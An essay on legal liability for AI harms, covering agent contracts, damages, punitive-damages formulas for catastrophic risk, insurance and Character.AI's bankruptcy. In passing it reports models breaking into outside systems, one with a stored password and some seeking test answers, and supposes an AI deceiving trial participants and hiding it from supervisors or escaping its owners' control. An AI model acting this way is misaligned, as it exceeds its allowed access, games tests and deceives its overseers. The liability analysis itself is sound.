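Anthropic also considers it unsettled whether an agent's actions bind the user who deploys it, according to *Anthropic affirme que les agents d'IA incontrôlés représentent un risque juridique incertain*, Wang and Godoy's Reuters story about an earlier version of the prospectus. Nearly every state already has a statute, drafted in 1999, under which a computer program can make a binding contract even if no person reviews it, but the drafters were thinking of software that follows fixed rules.

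Suppose a user asks an agent to reorder ten office chairs and it buys a thousand. The retailer will rely on the statute, and the user will say that nobody authorised the purchase. The retailer has the better argument if the order looked normal, since it had no way to know about the mistake. The user would then have to claim against the developer, and the cap would limit what they could recover. According to ConductAtlas, Anthropic's consumer terms make users responsible for what the agent does on their behalf. Yet the developer could probably have prevented the mistake most easily, by making the agent ask the user before any unusually large purchase.

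At a Reuters event in Austin on 25 September 2026, Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, rejected talk of agents that "break loose" and have desires of their own. He said that when someone tells a tool to do something and the tool does it, nobody asks what to do about the tool. He added that audit trails from recent incidents showed the systems carrying out instructions, according to CNA's *FTC chair suggests AI developers should be liable for conduct of agents*.

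That doesn't fit every incident. In one case that Anthropic disclosed, a model working on a test task that couldn't be completed found a stored password and used it to take control of another organisation's system, as Almazora (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO filing flags legal risks as Claude advisor offering expands*. Nobody is reported to have told it to do that, but someone had mistakenly left the test environment connected to the internet, so a court could still find human carelessness. Anthropic was running the test with an outside partner, so a court might have to divide the fault between them.

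Ferguson's remarks are less helpful when a customer is using the agent, because "whoever gave the instructions" could mean the developer that trained it or the user who typed the request. According to the CNA report, he pointed to developers, but according to Wang and Godoy, he pointed to developers or users. His record suggests some sympathy for developers. In 2024 he opposed an FTC settlement that penalised Rytr, the maker of an AI writing tool, because its customers could use the tool to write fake reviews, and the agency dropped the order after he became chairman. Zweifel-Keegan discusses that history alongside the new remarks in *A view from DC*. The two positions are compatible, because the developers in the hacking incidents were running the agents themselves, while Rytr's customers would have been the ones deceiving people.

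An FTC chairman's emphasis on audit trails is useful to anyone who expects to be in a case where a jury divides fault, though he has no say in the jury's decision. Zweifel-Keegan concludes that companies need tamper-proof logs of who authorised each task, what permissions the agent had and what limits applied. A deployer blamed for an agent's mistake could use those logs to show that it had set sensible limits and that the agent exceeded them. Without them, the jury may have little evidence beyond the developer's account of its own model.

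## Setting the amount to be paid

A company's share of the fault becomes a dollar amount only once a jury values the whole injury. Part of that valuation is arithmetic. If a parent who died earned $90,000 a year, spent $30,000 of it on their own needs and would have worked for another 30 years, the family has lost $60,000 a year for 30 years. Because the family can invest the award, courts reduce the total to its present value, which at 3% interest is about $1.2 million.

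If the same person survives but never works again, the lost earnings are the full $90,000 a year, worth about $1.8 million today, and care at $200,000 a year adds $3.9 million. A company can therefore owe several times more for disabling someone than for killing them. A business harmed by an AI agent can claim repair costs and lost profits if it can prove them with reasonable certainty and no contract rules them out.

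The jury then adds a sum for pain, or for the family's loss of companionship, without a formula. Weil calls this kind of calculation "pretty black box" in his AXRP interview. Experts testify, the jurors choose a number, and the judge overturns it only if no reasonable jury could have reached it.

When setting damages for a death, most states leave out what life was worth to the person who died. Regulators include this value when they decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost, and use a figure of around $10 million per life. They infer the figure from the extra pay people demand for dangerous work. If 10,000 workers each want an extra $1,000 a year to accept a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying, together they want $10 million for one expected death. Weil thinks tort damages tend to be lower mainly because of this omission, and wants courts to correct it. If courts award $3 million for a death,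 a developer has no financial reason to install a $6 million safeguard that would save one life, though a regulator would probably require it.

### Penalties per violation

A state that sues for civil penalties doesn't have to put a dollar value on anyone's injury. California's Unfair Competition Law allows up to $2,500 per violation, and its false advertising law allows up to another $2,500. When California sued Johnson & Johnson over its marketing of pelvic mesh implants, the trial judge counted 275,195 violations of the two statutes and imposed a penalty of $1,250 for each, or $344 million in total. In 2022 an appeals court reduced the total to $302 million by removing the violations based on sales representatives' oral statements, because the state hadn't proved what the representatives said.

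The total penalty depends mostly on how the court counts violations. Florida's consumer protection statute allows up to $10,000 for each wilful violation. If OpenAI had wilfully misled 20,000 Florida parents with one advertisement, the maximum would be $200 million if the court counted each parent as a violation, but $10,000 if it counted the advertisement as one. New Mexico has already won penalties from Meta by counting a large number of violations. Because such penalties depend on the number of deceptions rather than the damage done, a company may pay less for one misleading sentence that leads to a death than for a thousand that cause no harm.

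### Why an award might exceed the harm

Suppose a chatbot does $2 million of harm to each of four people, and only one of them works out the cause, sues and wins. If that person receives $2 million, the developer has paid for only a quarter of the harm and will take too little care. If the court orders it to pay $8 million, it pays for all of the harm. If h is the harm to each victim and p is the chance that a victim recovers, the total award should be h/p, with everything above h awarded as punitive damages.

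The table applies the rule to a $2 million injury, with awards in millions of dollars.

| Victims who recover | Total award needed | Punitive part | Punitive part as a multiple of compensation |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 in 4 | 8 | 6 | 3 |
| 1 in 10 | 20 | 18 | 9 |
| 1 in 50 | 100 | 98 | 49 |

Polinsky and Shavell (1998) argue in *Punitive Damages* that courts should ordinarily award punitive damages if, and only if, the defendant had a significant chance of escaping liability. The idea is more than two centuries old, but this is its best-known modern statement. When a chatbot helps someone plan a mass shooting, the police investigate and the families soon learn whom to sue, so the theory gives little reason for punitive damages, however badly the company behaved. But if a chatbot gives thousands of people slightly wrong advice about their medicines, few will ever connect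 an illness with that advice, so under the theory courts should award a large multiple of the harm even if the developer was merely careless. Calandrillo (2012) likewise sees no economic justification for requiring reprehensible conduct before a court can award punitive damages.

Estimating p is usually guesswork, but an AI developer's logs might make it easier. An expert could search a sample of conversations for the same bad advice and compare the number of likely victims with the number of claims.

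Polinsky and Shavell question punishment as a goal in its own right, because shareholders and customers often pay for a punitive award against a company while the employees who made the decision do not.

### What courts allow

American courts don't follow the economists' approach to punitive damages. They generally require malice or recklessness, which Weil describes as conduct that even a normally unreasonable person would avoid. California requires clear and convincing evidence of malice, oppression or fraud, and a plaintiff suing a corporation must tie the conduct to an officer, director or managing agent. The Los Angeles jury in the social media trial found malice. A plaintiff who wins under strict liability without proving wrongdoing gets only compensation.

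The Constitution also limits the size of the award. The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *State Farm Mutual Automobile Insurance Co. v. Campbell* (2003). In 1981 Curtis Campbell tried to pass six vans on a two-lane road in Utah and caused a crash that killed one driver and disabled another. His insurer, State Farm, could have settled for the policy limit of $50,000. It went to trial, assured the Campbells that their assets were safe, and lost, with a judgment of $185,849. State Farm's lawyer then suggested that the couple sell their house. State Farm eventually paid the whole judgment, but the Campbells sued it for bad faith and fraud.

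Utah's Supreme Court upheld $145 million in punitive damages on top of $1 million in compensation. It reasoned in part that State Farm hid its conduct so well that it would be punished in at most one case in 50,000. This is the economists' argument, and taken literally it would have justified a total of $50 billion. The U.S. Supreme Court overturned the award, saying that the rarity of punishment "had little to do with the actual harm sustained."

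The Court told judges to consider how reprehensible the conduct was, how the punitive award compares with the actual or potential harm to the plaintiff, and what civil penalties the law sets for similar conduct. Utah's civil penalty for fraud was $10,000. The Court refused to fix a maximum ratio but said that few awards above a single-digit multiple of compensation would be constitutional, and that when compensation is substantial, the limit may be one to one.

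Applied to the table, a single-digit limit lets courts restore full deterrence only if at least one victim in ten recovers, and a one-to-one limit only if at least half do. The Court suggested that a higher ratio might be justified when an injury is hard to detect, which leaves some room for the medicine example. But in 2007 it held, in *Philip Morris v. Williams*, that a jury may not punish a company directly for harm to people outside the case, and the multiplier is meant to charge the company for that harm. Sharkey (2024), in *State Farm Mutual Automobile Insurance Co v Campbell (2003)*, argues that a fixation on proportionality has kept courts from seeing punitive damages as a way to make companies pay for widespread harm. Many states also set their own limits. Florida generally caps punitive damages at three times compensation or $500,000, whichever is greater.

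### Charging for a catastrophe that didn't happen

The multiplier works only if somebody can sue and collect, which may be impossible after a catastrophe. Weil therefore proposes collecting the money beforehand, through lawsuits over smaller accidents that could easily have been much worse.

His standard example is an AI system that runs a clinical trial of a risky drug. It can't recruit enough people honestly, so it deceives or coerces some into taking part and hides this from its supervisors. The participants fall ill. The developer can afford to compensate them, but it released a system that deceives people to reach its goals, and it couldn't have been sure the deception would stop at a clinical trial.

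Suppose a release carries a 1% chance of such an accident and a 0.01% chance of a $5 trillion catastrophe. The catastrophe has an expected cost of 0.01% of $5 trillion, or $500 million, which no court could make the developer pay afterward. A court can charge for that risk only if the accident happens, which it does in one of every hundred such releases, so the punitive damages have to be $50 billion. A developer facing a 1% chance of paying $50 billion has an expected liability of $500 million, and would spend up to that amount to remove the catastrophic risk.

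Weil's *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* (2024) gives the general formula for one plaintiff's punitive damages:

S = N × (CP/CT) × (EP/EA)

N is the expected harm for which nobody could collect damages, CP is the plaintiff's compensation, and CT is the total compensable harm the developer's conduct was expected to cause. The last fraction adjusts for how closely the accident is related to the catastrophe. EP is an elasticity, equal to 1 if precautions that halve the plaintiff's expected harm also halve the catastrophic risk, and 0.2 if they cut that risk by only a tenth. EA is the average elasticity over all the compensable harms. A chatbot that misquotes an airline fare would add almost nothing to the award, because fixing it does almost nothing to prevent a disaster.

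If the accident in the example causes one plaintiff $20 million of harm, CT is 1% of that, or $200,000. CP/CT is then 100, and the formula gives $50 billion with an elasticity ratio of 1.

In Weil's own, milder example, 100 trial participants each suffer $100,000 of harm, and there was a 0.2% chance that the system would have caused $1 trillion of uninsurable harm. He charges the developer the expected loss of $2 billion, or $20 million per participant, without adjusting for the chance that the accident might never have happened. He also suggests estimating CT from the harm a system has actually done, which has the same effect. Calculated this way, the developer in the release above would owe only $500 million per accident, and so would expect to pay $5 million for a $500 million risk. This smaller figure works only if some accident of this kind is nearly certain. The larger figure does what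 Weil wants in principle, but it makes every practical problem worse.

### Who works out the odds

Weil expects that each side will bring experts and that the jury will choose between them. The experts could rely on tests of the model. For each route to disaster, one set of tests would estimate the chance that the model is capable of it, and another would estimate the chance that a capable model would take it. The sum of the expected harm from the tested routes is a minimum for N, since the testers may have missed some routes. They can use the accident to help choose which routes to examine, but they must judge the odds as a reasonable person would have done at the time of release.

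Jurors who already know about the accident may find it hard to judge how likely it was beforehand. Hastie and Viscusi argued in the 1990s that hindsight makes jurors exaggerate that likelihood and therefore set punitive damages poorly. Lempert's *Juries, Hindsight, and Punitive Damage Awards* disputed that their evidence justified changing the law. Neither side was considering odds of one in 10,000, where specialists often disagree by a factor of ten or more. A tenfold disagreement about the probability of the catastrophe moves the award from $50 billion to $500 billion.

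Weil replies that every policy on AI risk depends on some estimate of the risk, and that a jury makes its estimate after the system has failed, when people know more about it. He adds that juries can be inaccurate as long as they aren't biased, because developers respond to the average award. But this holds only if developers can pay every award. Suppose a jury is equally likely to award $10 billion or $90 billion, and the developer is worth $60 billion. The average award is the correct $50 billion, but the average payment is $35 billion, because the developer can pay only $60 billion of the larger award. Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, also expects juries' estimates to be ad hoc and highly variable, and suspects that developers would consider good lawyers a more reliable investment than safety.

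The economist Robin Hanson proposed a damages formula meant to leave less to the jury. His essay *Foom Liability* is about "foom", a scenario in which an AI system improves itself very quickly and escapes its owners' control. Hanson considers this less likely than many AI safety researchers do, and wanted a rule that would cost little if he is right. He combines strict liability and compulsory insurance with damages of D = (M + H) × F^N. H is the victims' harm, and the legislature sets M and F. N, which is unrelated to Weil's N, is how many of eight conditions contributed to the harm: the AI was improving itself, acted as an agent, had a wide range of tasks, deceived people intentionally, changed its values greatly, fought its owners for control, or stole other people's property, or its owners monitored it negligently.

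If M is $10 million, H is $20 million and F is 4, the developer owes $1.9 billion when three conditions contributed and nearly $2 trillion when all eight did. With F set at 2, those figures fall to $240 million and $7.7 billion. The amount owed therefore depends heavily on F, but a legislature sets F once, in public, before any accident, and every developer can read it.

Weil finds Hanson's formula arbitrary. It gives every condition equal weight, and several of them are matters of degree, so a jury would still have to decide whether a system was "sorta kinda" improving itself. It also fits loss of control much better than misuse. If a terrorist used a chatbot to attempt an attack with a pathogen, perhaps two of the eight conditions would apply, even if the attempt came close to killing millions. Weil's formula has the better target, but Hanson's is easier to use. Weil says he would welcome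 a statute with a simpler formula if someone could design a good one, but he doesn't think the technical work is advanced enough yet.

### Would companies remove only the near misses?

A developer that could owe $50 billion per accident has a strong reason to prevent the kinds of accidents that lead to lawsuits, which may be much cheaper than preventing catastrophes. For example, it could train a model never to deceive patients in a clinical trial without changing the model's willingness to deceive people elsewhere.

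Under the formula, a developer can't lower its expected punitive damages merely by making compensable accidents rarer. If it cuts the chance of such an accident from 1% to 0.1% and leaves the catastrophic risk alone, CT falls to a tenth of its previous value and the award per accident rises to $500 billion, so the developer still expects to pay $500 million. As Weil acknowledges, this fails if the developer eliminates such accidents completely. In practice it fails much sooner, because almost no company could pay $500 billion. In a comment under his *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil accepts that liability could push companies to eliminate the warning signs without doing much about the catastrophe, which is why he puts so much weight on elasticity.

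A developer could also choose not to disclose its near misses. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events and still couldn't identify the model responsible, according to Weil's *Who should be responsible for OpenAI's hack of Hugging Face?* OpenAI identified it five days after Hugging Face disclosed the break-in. According to Tech Policy Press, OpenAI had taken nearly a week to realise that its own models were involved. The prospect of paying $50 billion would worsen the problem Ramakrishnan raises, that liability discourages companies from looking for danger. The proposal therefore needs a separate duty to report incidents, with penalties for not reporting that are nearly as large as the punitive damages.

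### Whether near misses come first

Hanson argues that a catastrophe of the kind he describes requires so many things to go wrong that there should be many partial failures for each complete one. For example, an AI might try to hide its plans and fail, or take control of its server but not be capable enough to do much with it. Weil is more cautious, but says the proposal doesn't need many cases. If a statute sets the rule in advance, it is enough for developers to expect that a near miss will probably come before the catastrophe, and in the best outcome they are careful enough that nobody ever pays.

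The Hugging Face break-in suggests that near misses do occur with AI agents. OpenAI's models were only trying to get the answers to the test they were taking, and OpenAI could easily have paid for the limited harm they did. Weil writes that once the safeguards had failed, the models' narrow goal was the only barrier left, and that courts should consider punitive damages scaled to the uninsurable risk in cases like this. However, Hugging Face showed no sign of wanting to sue, and courts can't award damages for a near miss unless someone sues.

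There is less reason for optimism about pandemics. Someone who tries and fails to make a pathogen with a chatbot may hurt nobody and go unnoticed, so there would be no injury to sue over until an attempt succeeded.

### Would the award survive an appeal?

If the accident did $20 million of harm, punitive damages of $50 billion would be 2,500 times the compensation, and the Supreme Court has rejected a multiple of 145. The Court's test does consider potential harm to the plaintiff, and in 1993 the Court upheld an award of 526 times the actual damages, partly because the defendant's scheme could have cost the other side millions. But nearly all the people whom an AI catastrophe would have killed would not be plaintiffs in the case.

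The developer in the clinical trial may not have been reckless either, so a court would probably reject the award before calculating the ratio. Weil doesn't expect courts to drop the recklessness requirement by themselves, because they can't easily drop it for AI alone, and dropping it generally would change all of tort law, an objection Trout also raises. Weil would rather have legislatures act. He argues that a statute would warn companies what they might owe, and that fair warning is much of what the Constitution requires.

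A statute would help with notice, but it wouldn't remove the rule against punishing a company for harm to people outside the case. A legislature might do better to have the state collect the money as a civil penalty. The Court treats penalties set by statute as a benchmark for punitive damages, and the victims don't need $50 billion. Weil already proposes putting part of punitive damages into an AI safety fund, and Hanson would pay most of the excess to a wider group than the victims. But the Constitution also forbids excessive fines, so a $50 billion penalty for a $20 million accident could still be challenged.

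### Could the company pay?

Even if the award is valid, a developer worth $20 billion can't pay more than that, so it expects to pay only $200 million for a $500 million risk. Weil proposes compulsory insurance, but he understands that policies now tend to cover no more than about $10 billion. A LessWrong response to Hanson, also titled *Foom Liability*, suggests requiring the most ambitious AI companies to insure against $10 billion to $100 billion of damages.

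Trout would drop the huge award and charge for the risk in advance. Developers above a certain size would pay the government a fee for each training run, and the government would cover the losses from a disaster. In the example, the fee would be about $500 million, and collecting it would not require an accident, a plaintiff or a favourable ruling on ratios. To set the fees, the government would survey experts, including the developers, and pay them more for answers that turned out to be more common than the respondents had predicted. In theory, respondents do best under such a scheme by answering honestly, if most of the others do. Developers have a reason to understate the risk, so Trout would make sure that most respondents are independent, and might ignore a developer's answers when setting that developer's fee.

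Weil's objection to taxing AI, that nobody can measure how much risk a training run adds, also applies to these fees, which Trout recommends basing on the computing power used in training. Trout criticises the old fees for insuring nuclear plants because they depended on a plant's maximum output and so gave operators no reason to run it more safely. Under his own proposal, though, a developer that spent an extra $100 million making its model safer would pay the same fee as a careless rival of the same size, at least until the experts lowered their estimates for the whole industry.

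## Finding the money: company funds, insurance and bankruptcy

A $50 billion award would bankrupt most AI companies, and some can't pay far smaller awards. A judgment is an order to pay, but if the company ignores it, the claimant has to go back to court for orders that freeze its bank accounts or force a sale of its property.

A company that loses at trial usually appeals before paying. To stop the claimant from collecting during the appeal, it normally has to post a bond, in which another company promises to pay if the appeal fails. California generally requires a bond of one and a half times the award, so a developer appealing a $100 million judgment needs a $150 million bond. Florida caps the bond at $50 million, so if a family wins $200 million there and the developer becomes insolvent during the appeal, only a quarter of the award could be secured.

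### Where a company finds the money

A profitable company pays legal claims out of its revenue. CBS News' *Meta settles lawsuit alleging that social media is addictive, averting November trial* reports that in August 2026 Meta agreed to pay dozens of states up to $17.1 billion over its social media platforms. The maximum payment is about one month of Meta's 2025 revenue.

Most AI developers spend more than they earn, so they pay legal claims with money raised from investors. Once investors buy new shares, the money belongs to the company, and anyone with a judgment against the company can collect from it. In September 2025, Anthropic raised $13 billion and, within days, agreed to pay $1.5 billion to authors whose books it had copied. In October, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were both considering using investors' money to settle other large claims. Money that investors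 have promised but not yet handed over is less certain, because they may be free to withdraw if the company is in trouble.

Insurance can supplement the company's own money, up to the policy limit. Many policies count lawyers' fees towards that limit, so a $10 million policy has only $6 million left for the plaintiff after a $4 million defence. California doesn't let insurers cover punitive damages or deliberate harm. A Delaware court has held that Meta's insurers don't have to defend it against the social media suits, because those suits allege deliberate design choices rather than accidents. Plaintiffs who sue over a chatbot's design face a similar problem, since presenting the company's choices as deliberate improves their chance of punitive damages but weakens their claim on its insurance.

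If the company's funds and insurance aren't enough, it can sell what it owns, usually in bankruptcy. An AI developer may own little that a buyer will pay for. It often rents its computing power, its models lose value as rivals release better ones, and its engineers can leave. Lenders whose loans are secured by the company's property are also paid first when that property is sold.

### The judgment-proof problem

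A company is judgment-proof if it can't pay the damages it might owe. Shavell analyzed the consequences in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). Suppose a developer worth $5 billion has a 1% chance of causing $50 billion of harm, and a $100 million precaution would halve that chance. The precaution would cut the expected harm from $500 million to $250 million, so its benefit to society would exceed its cost by $150 million.

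The developer can't lose more than $5 billion, so under strict liability its expected payments are 1% of that, or $50 million. Spending $100 million on the precaution would reduce them by only $25 million, so the developer declines.

Shavell found that negligence has a slight advantage because a careful developer owes nothing and saves the full $50 million. That still isn't enough to make this developer take care, but under negligence a developer doesn't have to be as rich before it does. The table gives the saving in millions of dollars for developers of different sizes facing the same risk.

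| Developer's worth | Saving under strict liability | Saving under negligence | Takes the $100 million precaution |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 billion | 25 | 50 | Under neither rule |
| $12 billion | 60 | 120 | Under negligence only |
| $25 billion | 125 | 250 | Under both rules |
| $50 billion | 250 | 500 | Under both rules |

Judgment-proof companies also engage in too much dangerous activity. The $5 billion developer treats an expected harm of $500 million as a cost of $50 million, so it will release a model that earns only $60 million.

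The calculation uses a single number for the developer's worth, but the amount the owners stand to lose, which determines deterrence, may be very different from the amount claimants can collect as compensation. If most of the $5 billion reflects profits that investors expect in future, a catastrophe would probably wipe out much of it even if nobody sued. The owners would lose nearly everything, and the victims might be able to collect only a few hundred million dollars in cash. The threat of a lawsuit would then give the owners little extra reason to prevent a catastrophe.

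### What insurers will cover

Insurance could help victims collect from a richer company than the one that caused the harm. Most businesses have a general liability policy, which covers injuries to other people and damage to their property. These policies traditionally didn't mention AI, so a business whose chatbot hurt someone could argue that its insurer had to pay.

That is changing. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard wording for American insurers, introduced optional clauses that exclude injuries arising from generative AI. Two months earlier the Financial Times had reported that the insurers AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked regulators for permission to offer AI exclusions, although AIG said it had no plans to use them then. The exclusions matter most for deployers, which tend to rely on ordinary policies. If the farm supplier's policy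 had one, the neighbours poisoned after using its chatbot's advice could find that the supplier had neither the money nor the insurance to pay for its 30% share of the fault.

Developers need much larger policies. In October 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had obtained up to $300 million of cover for new AI risks with help from the insurance broker Aon, though one person told the paper the real figure was much lower. $300 million would come to a little over $4 million for each of the roughly 70 injury and state suits now pending against OpenAI, before lawyers' fees and assuming the policy covers those claims. The same sum would pay for 0.6% of a $50 billion catastrophe.

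OpenAI had also discussed setting up a captive, an insurance company that it would own. A captive doesn't bring in anyone else's money, so it helps victims only if the company puts real funds into it and keeps them out of reach of its other creditors. Anthropic warned in its October 2026 prospectus that the insurance industry may lack the capacity to cover AI companies' risks.

AI is hard to insure because many losses could come at once. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 businesses that use the same model, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of losing $1 million. If their failures are unrelated, about ten businesses claim in a typical year and very rarely more than 20, so the insurer needs about $20 million on hand. But if the failures would all come from one flaw in the model, there is a 1 in 1,000 chance each year that all 10,000 businesses claim, and otherwise none do.

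The average loss is still $10 million a year, but the insurer now needs $10 billion in capital. If its investors want an extra 5% a year for risking that money, premiums have to bring in $500 million a year on top of the $10 million for expected losses. Insurers can reduce the price by using the same capital to back unrelated risks, such as hurricanes, but they still need to know roughly how large the AI losses could be, and nobody knows that.

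Some insurers have nevertheless begun to sell AI policies. The German reinsurer Munich Re has insured the performance of AI models since 2018. In 2025 Armilla, a Canadian start-up, began selling policies through underwriters at Lloyd's, the London insurance market, that cover losses when an AI product performs worse than expected. The new policies cover tens of millions of dollars at most. That is enough for a retailer whose chatbot gives wrong advice, or for one family's claim, but far too little for a developer whose model fails everywhere on the same day.

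### The insurer as a private regulator

An insurer that pays for accidents has a reason to prevent them. It can inspect a customer before selling a policy, charge careless customers more, and refuse to cover a product until the customer fixes it. The Hartford Steam Boiler company, founded in 1866, inspected the boilers it insured at a time when boiler explosions were common. More recently, law professor John Rappaport's *How Private Insurers Regulate Public Police* (2017) shows insurers pressing small police departments to change their training and dismiss problem officers.

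Insurance can in principle solve the judgment-proof problem completely. Suppose the law required the $5 billion developer to insure against the whole $50 billion, and an insurer could provide the cover. Leaving aside the insurer's costs, the premium would be $500 million without the precaution and $250 million with it. The precaution would save the developer $250 million in premiums, so the developer would spend the $100 million it costs.

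Insurance premiums can reward a developer for taking a precaution only if the insurer can tell whether the developer has taken it. Otherwise the insurer has to charge the same premium either way, and the developer saves nothing by being careful. Insurance can then make developers less careful than they would be without it, as Shavell recognised in a 1986 article. An uninsured developer would spend $20 million to halve the risk if that saved it $25 million. A fully insured developer whose insurer couldn't tell whether it had taken the precaution would keep the $20 million.

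An insurer also has no financial reason to prevent harm above its policy limit. If a developer has a $300 million policy, halving a 1% risk of catastrophe saves the insurer $1.5 million on average, which wouldn't pay for much study of a frontier model. The insurer can instead exclude AI from the policy at no cost.

In *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance* (2022), the law professors Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz argue that insurers do much less to prevent losses than scholars have supposed. One of their examples is cyber insurance, where insurers had trouble learning which security measures worked, partly because attackers kept changing their methods. Insurers covering AI face the same problem, and a developer can replace its model several times during one policy year.

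The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an American start-up, is trying to supply the information insurers lack. It publishes a safety standard for AI agents, has agents tested against it, and arranges insurance for companies whose agents pass. If its customers have fewer claims than other companies, insurers will have evidence for charging careful companies less. The approach suits agents that often cause small losses, because insurers can learn from a few hundred claims, but it can't help them price a catastrophe that hasn't happened.

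### How Character.AI ran out of money

Character.AI's bankruptcy shows that an AI company can become judgment-proof long before a catastrophe occurs. Former Google engineers founded the company, and in 2023 investors led by Andreessen Horowitz put in $150 million at a $1 billion valuation. Its active users spent an average of two hours a day talking to its chatbots, and every conversation cost the company money.

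Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) reports figures from a court declaration by the chief executive, Colin Adams. Character.AI spent $13.8 million a month on computing in 2024 and $10 million a month in 2025, while its total revenue, including subscriptions and advertising, never exceeded $5.3 million a month. By August 2026 it was losing $8 million to $9 million a month, which the company described as an improvement.

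The lawsuits weren't the only cause of Character.AI's bankruptcy. From January to August 2026, computing and staff together cost about $9.5 million a month. Business Today's *Character.AI bankruptcy explained* reports that revenue peaked at $5.3 million in August. If so, those two costs would account for about $4 million of that month's loss, and legal bills would be part of the rest. According to *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* (Koebler, 2026), the company partly blamed its legal costs but said the business was unsustainable even without them.

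In January 2026, Character.AI agreed in principle to settle with five families, as did Google, which had hired Character.AI's founders in a 2024 licensing deal. The Los Angeles Times' *Disney strikes $20-million deal for Character.ai's assets* reports that the settlements covered suits in Colorado, Florida, Texas and New York. The amounts are secret. CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* reports that Kentucky also sued in January, and that Pennsylvania sued in May over a chatbot that allegedly claimed to be a psychiatrist and gave a fake licence number.

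Employees began to leave. By late summer managers doubted that the company could survive the resignations, according to CNA's *US states seek children's data protections in Character.AI bankruptcy*. In September Disney hired most of the staff and let them keep the chatbots running for the time being. Character.AI filed for Chapter 11 in Delaware on 12 October. It put its assets and liabilities at $50 million to $100 million each, according to CNA's *Character.AI files for bankruptcy, agrees to sell some assets for $20 million* (2026).

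### The families' place in the queue

A Chapter 11 filing automatically freezes lawsuits against the company. Claimants file claims with the bankruptcy court for what they are owed and wait. The freeze doesn't usually protect other defendants, so a family can still pursue Google unless it has already settled with Google too.

The German news site F-NEWS, citing Reuters, reported that the January settlements were neither final nor paid when the company filed for bankruptcy. Jones (2026) writes in *Character.AI's December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids' Data* that Megan Garcia's case ended in October with a settlement and a dismissal. The two accounts are compatible, because a dismissal ends a lawsuit but doesn't prove that the settlement was paid, and Google may have paid its part separately.

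Bankruptcy law ranks the people the company owes. Secured lenders come first, up to the value of their security. Next come the costs of the bankruptcy, including its lawyers, and then some unpaid wages and taxes. The families rank below these as general unsecured creditors, alongside suppliers with unpaid bills. A signed settlement gives a family little advantage over an untried lawsuit, except that it fixes the amount. Punitive damages and most civil penalties rank lower still in a liquidation, and shareholders come last.

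The money has to come from two sales. Disney offered $20 million for a permanent, non-exclusive licence to some of Character.AI's technology and for certain legal claims Character.AI could have brought. *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* (Rijo, 2026) explains that everything else, including the app and the brand, was offered separately. Smirks and Pangs Acquisition, a new company whose owners were at first undisclosed, offered $10 million for the app. *Character.AI's Ch. 11 Bidder OK'd After Identity Revealed* (Russ, 2026) reports that Judge Brendan Shannon accepted this as the opening bid on 24 November, after a court filing had named the bidder's backer as an affiliate of the investment firm Octave.

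Smirks and Pangs won the auction with $24.7 million in cash. CNA's *Character.ai to sell app and ongoing business for $24.7 million cash* reports that other elements bring the bid's total value to $32 million. The two sales would raise $44.7 million in cash, less than 5% of what investors thought the company was worth three years earlier.

Neither sale was final by 5 December. The judge had set a hearing for 7 and 8 December, and the company hoped to complete the sales around the end of the month. On 3 December the state attorneys general and the court's consumer privacy watchdog asked to delay the hearing by a week (Geoghegan 2026, *State AGs Seek Delay Of Character.AI's Ch. 11 Sale Hearing*). At the company's earlier rate of loss, a week would cost its creditors about $2 million, though it now has far fewer employees to pay.

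As a hypothetical example, suppose the bankruptcy and running losses use up $15 million of the $44.7 million, no lender has security, and general unsecured claims total $75 million. Unsecured creditors would then receive about 40 cents per dollar owed, so a family with a $5 million settlement would get about $2 million. If other injured users proved another $75 million of claims, the family would get about $1 million.

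Disney may pay far more for Character.AI's people than for its technology. Business Today reports that Disney expects to spend $180 million over three years on 66 former Character.AI employees. None of that money goes to creditors. *State AGs Urge Judge To Reject Character.AI IP Sale* (Archer, 2026) reports that the states complain Disney had secured its purchase before the bankruptcy began. Disney could answer that employees are free to change jobs, and that without its help the chatbots might have gone offline before anyone could buy them.

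The judge let the sale process continue over the states' objections but didn't approve the legal releases that Disney and the former employees had negotiated, according to Realtid's *Disney tog 66 av 86 anställda*, a Swedish report that cites Reuters. This could matter to the families because a release would give up a possible claim against Disney. If Disney took something valuable from the failing company without paying a fair price, the bankrupt company may be able to sue for the difference and share the proceeds among its creditors.

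The states' objections to selling users' data also affect the price. Infobae's *Character.AI será vendida en una subasta por quiebra* (2026) reports that, according to the states, the company has more than 21 million American accounts, at least 2.1 million of them registered by people who gave an age under 18. Some users had told the chatbots about self-harm or suicidal thoughts. The company says it won't transfer minors' accounts, but Jones reports that the states also want the judge to exclude other sensitive conversations and the models trained on them. A buyer would pay less without those conversations and models, leaving a smaller sum for the families to share. The families may still prefer to exclude them, since some of the conversations could be their own children's.

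Buyers in bankruptcy usually take a company's assets free of old claims, except for debts they agree to assume. If the court approves the sale on the usual terms, the new owner can keep running the app and owe the families nothing. Anyone the app harms later will have to sue the new owner, a company formed in November.

A family settling with a company that is losing money can partly protect itself by asking for payment on signing, and for a promise from a richer co-defendant or an insurer to pay if the company doesn't. A quick payment isn't completely safe, because a bankrupt company can sometimes reclaim money it paid to creditors in the 90 days before it filed. Money from an insurer is usually safe from this.

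### Compulsory insurance

Nearly every state requires drivers to carry liability insurance because many could not pay for the injuries they might cause. The same argument applies to companies like Character.AI, which estimated its total liabilities at no more than $100 million, with the families' claims only part of that. A law requiring chatbot companies with young users to carry, say, $50 million of liability insurance could have given the families an insurer to collect from even if the company could not pay.

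Required insurance would also have forced the company to face the cost of its risks while it was still growing. An insurer would have asked how the chatbots responded to suicidal teenagers before setting a premium. If the premium had been too high, the company could have kept minors off the app or improved its safeguards. But legislators would have to override insurers' new AI exclusions, at least for injuries to people, because otherwise the required policy might not cover harm caused by chatbots. They would also have to decide whether the insurer must pay when the company acted deliberately.

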